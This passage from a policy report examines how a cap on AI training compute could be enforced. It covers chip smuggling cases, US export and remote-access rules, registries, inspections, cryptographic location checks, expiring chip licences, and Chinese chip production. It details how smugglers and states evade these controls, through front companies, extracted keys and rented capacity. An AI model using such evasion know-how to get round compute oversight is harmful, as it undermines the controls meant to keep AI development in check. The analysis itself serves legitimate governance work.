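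Some companies already do more than the law requires by verifying customers' addresses, forbidding resale by contract and auditing their distributors' sales. CNAS doubts that these measures will reduce smuggling much, because most of it probably happens after the distributors have sold the chips. CNAS wants Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market, to demand strict checks throughout its distribution network and stop supplying firms that refuse.

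A well-prepared buyer can still pass a seller's checks. In one case, which CNAS cites from the news site The Information, a broker helped a Chinese company set up a Malaysian firm with its own website and email address. The broker also rented data-centre space, where any visiting Nvidia staff would have found the 2,400 H100s the company had ordered. Some weeks later the chips were shipped to China.

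A licence requirement lets officials examine a sale before it happens. US officials had drafted such a rule for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The final rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also covers Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Washington considers all these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the rule's text as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sales to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

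Officials will judge each application on its merits, including how well the country enforces its own export controls. The exception for companies headquartered in the United States applies only if monthly reports name the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity. Those reports matter because an American address is weak evidence that a company is legitimate, as the alleged front company in the Tampa case suggests.

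Smugglers may move to a sixth country. The Commerce Department can add destinations to the rule, and it has said it may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations if a country tolerates evasion. But the final rule came sixteen months after the leaked draft, and a broker can set up a company in a new country much faster than that.

The same rule covers chips that never enter China. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also applies to chips already installed,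 so an operator who starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale needs a licence. Services used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

A figure of 750 H100s may be a sensible starting point for an export control, but it would be far too high under a strict cap, because that many chips at half utilisation would break the MIRI draft's training ban in about 15 days.

### Ownership

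A registry could show who owns chips and where they are after the first sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in less than a year. Data-centre operators would register their chips, and each resale would require an update with the new owner's name.

CNAS has drafted a reporting rule that BIS could adopt without new powers or money. It would apply to anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled items within three months, if a foreign company or place is involved. The old owner would have until the end of the following month to report each item's serial number, its new owner and the operator of its new site. CNAS modelled the text on an existing requirement for thermal imaging cameras.

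A registry would help because smugglers would have to lie to BIS or stay silent, and an inspector could compare the record with the machines on site. Had there been one, somebody would have had to account for Megaspeed's missing chips. Distributors who failed to report would risk fines and the loss of their supply.

The CNAS threshold is too high for a strict cap. A dealer could move 100 chips every three months without reporting any of them, and the yearly total of 400 is enough for three clusters able to break the MIRI ban. The monthly reports under the November rule include product names and quantities, but the National Law Review does not list serial numbers among the required details. Without serial numbers, an inspector can't tell whether the machines on site are the ones in the report.

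### Inspections

Inspectors can check a random sample of machines instead of every chip. If 5 per cent of the machines in a data centre are fakes, checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, while if only 1 per cent are fakes, it takes about 300 checks. But the inspectors must choose the machines themselves and make sure that they work, given the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case.

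An operator could pass an inspection and then ship the chips elsewhere before the next one. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose security cameras and exit controls between visits, as in some nuclear agreements. They also propose encouraging owners to keep their chips in a small number of buildings. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections or continuous monitoring. Both require access, which governments have to grant.

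### Location verification

Automatic checks could replace many of these visits. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and returns the signature. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that the reply came from a device with that private key, and measures how long the exchange took.

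The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal can travel faster than light:

**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Someone trying to cheat could use a direct radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 km per second and raises the limit to 1,500 km.

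The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Real networks also add delays, because cables rarely run straight and routers take time. An honest owner may therefore fail to prove that a chip is nearby, but a distant chip cannot appear nearby unless someone has copied its key.

If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km away. For a server in Taipei, the reply would have to arrive in less than 2 milliseconds, because the Chinese coast is within about 200 km. The server would therefore need to be close to the data centre and have a fast connection. Chips near the Chinese border would be the hardest to verify as being outside China.

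CNAS wants buyers to verify their chips within a month of shipment and regularly afterwards. The chip designer would keep a list of customers, investigate when a notable batch went unverified and inform BIS. A missed verification does not show where the chips have gone, and a power cut can also cause one. But the designer would know which customer to ask, probably within weeks of the chips' departure.

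A successful location check shows only that a device with the right key answered from within a certain area. If someone extracts the key, a small computer in Singapore could answer for a chip running in Shenzhen. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or whether it is training a forbidden model. For example, a chip in Malaysia could pass every check while a Chinese company rents it.

The H100 has a private key, but Scher and Thiergart don't know how well Nvidia has protected it. They suspect that existing chips could not withstand an attack by a capable state, and they expect that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. Barnett and colleagues therefore rate hardware-based location tracking as low in readiness, meaning that not even working prototypes exist. CNAS is more optimistic and calls the underlying measures "well-established". The two judgements are compatible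 if CNAS is considering attacks by commercial smugglers, while Barnett and colleagues are considering attacks by governments with physical access to the chips and billions to spend.

Older chips are a bigger problem. CNAS proposes adding location verification through an update to the chips' built-in software, but an owner who has smuggled a chip can decline it. Scher and Thiergart describe fitting a secure processor beside the chip and sealing both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that development would take one or two years, and production and installation another year. Technicians would need physical access to every chip, so this would work only for chips the authorities had already found.

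### Licences that expire

Chips could also require a current licence to run normally. A regulator would give each chip a signed licence for a limited period or amount of computation. The chip would check the signature and, when the licence ran out, stop or slow down until its owner supplied another. The idea is called offline licensing because the owner could deliver the licence as a file, without connecting the chip to the internet. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international regulator might not need to know where such chips were.

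The length of a chip's licence limits how much computation a thief can get from it. Someone who stole 120 H100s just after renewal of a 90-day licence could perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at half utilisation, slightly below the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. With a 30-day licence, the thief would need nearly 400 chips to reach that threshold before the licence expired.

Licensing would be the most effective measure against chips that disappear after sale, because they would stop working wherever they were once their licences expired, but it also requires the most trust. Whoever holds the regulator's signing key can turn off other people's data centres by refusing to renew their licences, and a spy who steals the key can license any smuggled chip. Few governments would let a rival hold such a key alone. Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-based restrictions on chip use as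 low in readiness.

### Staff, money and informants

Staff still have to follow up when a check fails. According to CNAS, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in mid-2025. A year earlier, it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the United States and China also reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

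The bureau's budget in mid-2025 was $191 million, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following fiscal year. CNAS supported the request and also wanted intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and warn BIS of diversions before they happened. CNAS calculated that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. BIS can impose large penalties, as it did in 2023 when it fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei, but Seagate is an established company that could pay.

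Informants could partly make up for the staff shortage. Smuggling on the scale that prosecutors describe involves warehouse workers, drivers, auditors and salespeople, and any of them could report it. CNAS recommends a reward scheme like the one created in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. CNAS also recommends letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. It would open both schemes to foreigners, since most violations probably happen abroad.

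In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected and be protected against dismissal. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A $200 million fine would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million, which might well persuade a member of a smuggling ring to talk.

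The reward depends on the fines actually collected, which limits the incentive to report. A smuggling company may own almost nothing, as Alan Hsu's did, or close before BIS fines it, and an informant who exposes it may get nothing. The scheme should work best against established firms, such as large server makers, where an informant could become rich. To attract reports about shell companies, Congress could pay a fixed reward for each chip that investigators recover.

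### Congress and Nvidia

By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking. The original text of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have required location verification on restricted AI chips within six months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also make chip manufacturers share credible information about diversion.

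Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but both chambers still have to vote. Eastland says the Commerce Department would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" might let Commerce accept an inventory that the owner compiles, which would do much less against smuggling than requiring a signed reply from each chip.

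Leaders have agreed to attach two more bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January. That version would have let Congress stop individual licences by joint resolution. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

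On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees had also asked for the Remote Access Security Act (National Herald, *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*). That bill, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license the remote use of controlled chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Eastland does not list it among the bills that leaders cleared, but she reports that the AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on remote access.

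Nvidia already has location software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The software estimates location from this data and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Using it was at first voluntary for nearly everyone. Nvidia then reportedly required Southeast Asian companies to use it if they wanted official partner status, and on 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The announcement came one day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to Congress.

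Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. The software runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But only the two newer generations support its cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Under Epoch AI's assumptions, H100s and H200s made up most of the chips smuggled in 2024.

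Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. It could stop selling to them, which would be a severe penalty for a company that rents out Nvidia chips but would do little to deter a buyer who intends to send a whole shipment to China and then close the business.

### Objections and replies

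Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has since weakened that argument by requiring customers to use its own tracking software. The objection still applies where a determined state has the chips, because software that works with cooperative customers may fail against engineers who can open the chip.

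Critics also fear that tracking would create a security hole. Hackers could attack any program that communicates with an outside server, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably suspect that an American chip with a location feature might also spy on its owner or shut down during a crisis. CNAS replies that location verification doesn't have to give the designer any other data and that the owner decides when to respond. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Nvidia's program is open source, so customers can inspect it, and it can't disable chips. These are good answers for location checks, though customers can't inspect the chip's hardware as easily as the program. They don't apply to offline licensing, which works only if the chip can be disabled.

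Customers who lose trust in American suppliers could turn to Chinese ones. American officials want other countries to build their AI systems on American technology before China offers a good alternative, and each new condition on sales makes that harder. CNAS expects Nvidia to lose little money, because American demand is strong enough to absorb the chips that the company does not sell to risky customers. But the United States could still lose influence if those customers buy from China instead. Chinese chips are a poor substitute for now, but this risk will grow as they improve.

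This argument would change under a cap that included China, because Chinese chips would have to meet the same tracking requirements and buyers could not escape them by changing supplier. The American and Chinese governments could also examine the designs and share control of the registry. Without China, strict tracking of American chips could increase the number of chips that inspectors cannot see.

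### New leaks and chips already gone

Production counts, licences for transit countries and a registry with inspections should do the most to stop new leaks, and none of them requires new technology. Location verification would make them cheaper and faster. Even together, these measures would probably not be enough to enforce a low cap. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If the measures had stopped 90 per cent of that flow, the remaining 48,000 would still supply 400 clusters of 120 H100s in a single year. The same result would be a success for the bans at 10^27 FLOP, because it would take two and a half years of such leakage to collect the 120,000 H100s that can break them in 100 days, and someone would have to bring all those chips together.

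Few of these measures would recover chips that have already been smuggled. Manufacturers can't add expiring licences to machines they can't reach, and an American registry would at best list a smuggled chip's last honest owner. Scher and Thiergart would use owners' declarations, intelligence work and informants to find existing chips, and they expect this to be less reliable than tracking new ones. Finding chips in China would also require Chinese officials to question dealers, compare sales records and enter data centres. They are more likely to do this under an agreement that also limits the United States.

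## What states outside an agreement could buy, rent or make

Tracking and inspections work only if a government lets inspectors in, or at least punishes smugglers. A state that rejects limits on AI may do neither. How far it could advance AI depends on the chips it already owns, can rent abroad and can make.

### Three kinds of non-compliance

The term "rogue state" can refer to any of three situations. The first is a non-party state, which never joins the agreement. It breaks no promise, so it can use every chip on its territory openly and indefinitely. The members know from the start which state it is, but without inspections they may know little about what it is training. They will also refuse to sell it chips, so it will usually have plenty of time but not much hardware.

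A party that cheats in secret declares most of its chips and keeps the rest off the register. It needs a hidden site and staff who stay quiet, and the other members may get no warning until an informant talks. If a country had two million H100-equivalents and hid 1 per cent, it could use those 20,000 to break the MIRI draft's training ban in about 14 hours at half utilisation. Breaking a ban set at 10^27 FLOP would take about 19 months. The cheat could also be a company hiding chips from its own government, which should then want to help the inspectors.

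A state that leaves the agreement openly does not need to hide or smuggle anything. Its declared chips are already installed, powered and connected, often in the large sites where the agreement required it to put them. Expelling the inspectors gives other states an unmistakable warning, but that warning may come very late. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours and 10^27 in less than four months. A real project would take longer because developers have to prepare data and run trials, but they could do much of that work before the state left.

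### Buying

A state that stays outside an agreement keeps whatever chips it bought beforehand, and China's stock shows how many that can be. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, projected in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. About 790,000 were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold to Chinese companies until American officials tightened export rules in 2023. Another 1.9 million were weaker models for the Chinese market, mainly the H20, and 1.9 million were Huawei's Ascend chips.

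A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power, since an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's estimates give a better idea of the total. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of China's AI computing power, the country had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025.

Exporting governments also change their minds. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 American officials had approved chip sales to Chinese buyers. Tencent was cleared to receive 150,000 chips and Alibaba half as many, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Few of the approved chips have arrived, but members of an agreement would face the same commercial pressure to make exceptions for good customers. A few months of permissive licensing could supply a state outside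 the agreement with chips that it would use for years.

### Renting

A company that cannot buy chips can rent time on someone else's and send its data over the internet or on hard drives. For years American rules left Chinese companies free to do this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. The rules of October 2023 prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

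The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* describes one such arrangement. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 hardware, each with 72 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had helped it find a customer, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had broken American law, even though Inspur, a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

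Those 2,304 chips amount to about 5,200 H100-equivalents. They would be of little use for training a frontier model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But a training run using them at half utilisation could break the MIRI draft's training ban in a little over two days.

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* described two American firms with Chinese owners, including Aivres. Aivres had shared Inspur's name until the United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Citing a *New York Times* analysis of trade records, CBS News reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. The Aivres chips went to two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided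 cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance.

The other firm, RiCloud AI, is based in San Jose and owned by a company based in Shenzhen. It became an official Nvidia partner within ten weeks of being incorporated. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. The American government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of any wrongdoing, and the investigation does not establish that either firm's chips entered China.

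A company's address reveals little about who controls it. Nvidia used to break down its sales by billing address. When it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, another $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales were attributed to Chinese companies. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a sale to a subsidiary inside the United States is a domestic sale, not an export.

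The House of Representatives tried to close the rental route in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes that the act would let BIS license remote use and penalise unlicensed use. The Senate has not passed the act, and the remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act are closer to becoming law.

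Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that requires a supplier to a foreign data centre to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, officials presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Data centres that already gave Chinese companies access to more than the rule's threshold, about 750 H100s, have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

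The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but then claimed much of the same authority without the act. BIS also maintains that some earlier rentals had been illegal since 2023, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

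Nvidia has told customers that it will no longer sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. That rule would apply to a data centre built for Chinese customers, but not to a large cloud company that rents them a tenth of a much bigger stock of chips.

The rule still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. Only linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so a customer could exceed it in total by renting from several unconnected operators, none of which would need a licence. Chinese companies could also rent from operators that use non-American chips.

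Under a cap, inspectors could monitor the work in any data centre in a member state, whoever the customer was, and the operator could stop a suspicious run. To avoid this, a non-party state would have to rent from an operator in another non-party state, or from one who deceives the inspectors. Even then, it would depend on the operator for every hour of computation. But once a model was finished, the state could copy it and take it home, and cutting off access after that would not deprive it of the model.

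### Making: how much China produces

Of the states likely to stay outside an agreement, only China has a substantial AI chip industry. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Shanghai company SMIC is China's leading manufacturer of advanced processors.

Estimates of Huawei's production are rough. CSIS's figure of 1.9 million Ascend chips is a projection for 2024 and 2025 together, and most of those chips are older models much slower than Nvidia's best. The figure may also include processors that TSMC made before American authorities began to investigate its work for Huawei, so it does not measure what SMIC can make.

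Epoch AI's figures imply a rough upper limit on the computing power of Chinese chips. If China had two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, smuggled chips and H20s supplied about 880,000 of them. That leaves about 1.1 million for Chinese chips and older Nvidia ones. The 790,000 A800s and H800s would account for between 250,000 and 790,000 of these, depending on the mix, because an H800 matches an H100 in 8-bit speed and an A800 has about a third of it. Chinese chips would then have supplied between 300,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents. Even this range could be wrong, because it combines one organisation's median with another's projection.

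Production figures for 2026 are clearer for individual chip models than for the total. The new Ascend 950 chips perform 10^15 8-bit operations per second, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, so each is worth half an H100. Inc. Russia reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of one version, the 950DT, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Those chips, none of them American, would be equivalent to at least 80,000 H100s.

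The table shows how long several stocks of chips, running at half utilisation, would take to cross the lowest and highest proposed compute thresholds for a training ban. The last row assumes, unrealistically, that all of China's chips could work on one training run.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rental without a licence under the November rule | about 750 | 15 days | 42 years |
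| The Jakarta servers | about 5,200 | 2 days | 6 years |
| DeepSeek's planned Ascend site | 80,000 | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million | 8 minutes | 6 days |

Half utilisation may be too optimistic for Ascend chips. Inc. Russia notes that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia hardware and use Chinese chips mainly to run finished models. Nvidia has refined its software for more than fifteen years, and Huawei's software handles fewer kinds of calculation well. Huawei's chip-design subsidiary says this software barrier has weakened over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently published tools that make them easier for other developers to use. Even at a quarter of its peak speed, the Inner Mongolian site would break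 the higher ban in about ten months.

Huawei plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, several months earlier than it had announced. It expects performance to roughly double with each generation up to the Ascend 980 in 2029. Faster designs are of limited use if factories can't make enough of the chips, and Huawei's Eric Xu says the company cannot meet even domestic demand. He also says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but that is easier than it was because American and Chinese restrictions have kept out most of Nvidia's better chips.

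### What holds Chinese production back

Manufacturers make processors by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers. Extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns in a single exposure, but American and Dutch export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore has to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and build up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures, a method called multi-patterning. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

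Multi-patterning is slower and tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each extra exposure can introduce misalignment or a defect. A factory that raised its yield from 30 to 60 per cent would double its output of working chips without buying more machines. Estimates of Chinese production therefore depend heavily on SMIC's yields, which are not public. CSIS expects China to keep both its yields and its manufacturing capacity secret, so outside estimates may be much too high or much too low.

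China is trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machines. Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype and hoped to use it to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and large volumes in 2027. Foreign governments can still limit China's use of older machines to some extent, because these need maintenance. The pending Match Act would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. According to Eastland, the current text would instead require them to get American permission.

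Memory may now be a tighter bottleneck than processors. An AI chip spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory to keep its processor busy. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make this memory in volume. CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, is reportedly making early test batches of an advanced type. According to OhmyNews, CXMT planned to devote 20 per cent of its capacity to high-bandwidth memory in 2026, but its share prospectus lists no such project. Huawei ships chips with high-bandwidth memory of its own design but doesn't say who makes the memory.

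A source told Reuters that Chinese companies have obtained some of their memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron through grey-market channels since Washington tightened its controls in December 2024 (CNews, *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ*, 2026). Inspectors who track only finished AI chips would miss this trade, although it determines how many chips a Chinese factory can complete.

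Huawei's prices suggest that the best memory is scarce. By September 2026 it was asking more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT and more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) for a 950PR. Both chips belong to the same generation, but the 950DT's memory moves data 2.5 times as fast. Per unit of 8-bit speed, the 950DT costs more than twice as much as an H100 did in 2025, and the 950PR costs somewhat less. Huawei can evidently supply processing power at a competitive price, but it charges far more for a chip that also has the memory needed for training.

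These limits matter most to a country that wants to keep up with the United States. CSIS argues that China can gather enough chips to match the largest American clusters for a while, but that a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips will fail once a single model needs millions of them. A cap would stop the American clusters from growing, so China would need only a fixed amount of computing power to be dangerous. Chinese factories can already supply enough to reach the threshold in every ban proposed so far.

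### Why China could lead an agreement or do without one

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement without China would therefore gain very little time, and no other state could offer the United States as much in return for restraint. China also has reasons to join. It is behind in computing power, so a shared limit would keep the American lead from growing, and its leaders would presumably lose as much as anyone if AI systems escaped human control.

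China's chip industry makes it worth having as a partner, but also gives it an alternative to imported chips. If the United States and its allies refused to sell AI chips, most other states would lose access to new ones, while China would lose the best ones and carry on with its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese developers have adapted to scarce hardware with more efficient methods, so chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. That is a good argument against relying on export controls alone, but the think tank still thinks hardware matters, since it mentions compute thresholds among the measures it would combine with others.

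China's position should also improve with time. As its chips and memory get better, it loses less by staying out of an agreement and could achieve more if it joined and later left. American officials who want China to join would therefore have more to offer now than in 2029, if Huawei keeps to its schedule. Export controls slow China's chipmakers, but they also give Beijing a strong reason to fund them. According to ServerNews, Chinese officials began pushing companies towards domestic chips after the American ban on the H20, and Huawei presents guaranteed supply as an advantage over faster imported chips.

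### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Much less is known about AI hardware in Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule covers foreign data centres that serve companies from Russia, Iran and Cuba as well as China. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires applicants to list any remote users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. American officials evidently think that such customers might rent computing power through China or a third country. But the rules are not evidence that any of them has done so on a large scale, and they don't show what hardware these countries have.

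Public information is too thin for a good estimate of any of the three states' compute in H100-equivalents. None is known to make advanced AI chips in quantity, so they would have to get them from abroad. The smuggling routes that prosecutors describe for China could also supply other buyers, and any of these governments could afford 120 H100s, which are enough to break the MIRI draft's ban on training. With the same chips, a government could also break the draft's ban on post-training within ten days by starting from a model that someone else had released.

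Finishing a run of 10^27 FLOP within 100 days would take 120,000 H100s. These would have cost almost $4 billion in 2025, excluding buildings and electricity, and they amount to about a quarter of the AI chips smuggled into China that year, by Epoch AI's median estimate. A state under sanctions would struggle to buy that many through front companies without anyone noticing. It would do much better with China as a supplier. Huawei already sends chips to a few foreign customers, but it gives priority to Chinese ones and plans no wider expansion for now. If China joined an agreement and kept its export promises, Russia, Iran and North Korea would lose their most plausible source of large numbers of chips.

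### The Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar can afford a very large cluster and have plenty of energy to run it, but they do not make their own chips and have bought them openly from American companies. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have announced large AI data centres, but announcements are a poor guide to how many chips are installed, and there is little public evidence of the number.

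American officials should know more than the public does, because they license the sales. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf monarchies. As long as the United States remains the supplier, it can refuse new chips to a Gulf state that stays outside an agreement, but it could not easily take back chips already delivered. A monarchy that lawfully bought 120,000 H100-equivalents and then refused to join could break the ban with even the highest threshold without smuggling any chips.

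Gulf investors also own computing power elsewhere. Indosat, which bought the servers in Jakarta, is a joint venture between the Qatari company Ooredoo and a Hong Kong conglomerate. If an agreement counted chips only by their owner's nationality, it would be hard to decide which country the chips in Jakarta belonged to. Inspectors would do better to count chips by location, since the host government has to let them in.

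### Could the United States and China bring in or contain everyone else?

Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. It would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. They expect the coalition either to integrate other potential AI developers or to suppress their work enough that it poses no threat. Without this enforcement, they think, the next closest developer would probably undermine a deal between the two powers within a couple of years.

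No state other than the United States and China is close to having a complete chip industry of its own. But the two powers could not control the supply of chips by themselves, because it also depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Washington has persuaded the governments of these suppliers, with some difficulty, to restrict sales to China. They would probably accept limits more readily if their largest customers had accepted them too. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, so it might object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a separate party.

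If those suppliers took part, the coalition could probably stop any other state from assembling a cluster large enough for a 10^27 FLOP run, provided it acted before countries such as the Gulf monarchies built up large stocks of chips. It would have little chance of preventing every run at 10^24 FLOP, because such a run needs only 120 H100s, which are cheap enough to obtain, and hundreds of thousands of chips have already escaped control. Scher and colleagues claim only that outsiders would pose no threat, which could be true even if some of these runs went ahead. But they set the limit at 10^24 because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, so they can't be confident that a small violation would be harmless.

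The claim also assumes that both governments are very worried about superintelligence. Recent policy shows that the American government is far from that worried. Within a single year, it approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies and then restricted the rental of much smaller numbers. A coalition would find it hard to hold smaller states to their promises if its leaders changed course that often. Neither power could rely on this arrangement to contain the other. If China left after several more years of progress in chipmaking, it might still be able to train AI models even if the United States refused to sell it anything.

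## Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can follow a new AI chip from the factory, but chips delivered before an agreement began have already passed through distributors, resellers and sometimes smugglers. Nobody has a full list of where they are. Governments that want to include these chips under a cap have to persuade the owners to declare them or search for them.

### The chips that already exist

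The danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so perfect monitoring of new chips would not remove it. If a million chips are missing when the world has 20 million, and manufacturers then make another 20 million, the missing share halves but the missing million can still do the same training runs. Hidden chips break down, and their owners will struggle to replace them if no new ones leak out, so the hidden stock should shrink. But as algorithms improve, each surviving chip can achieve more.

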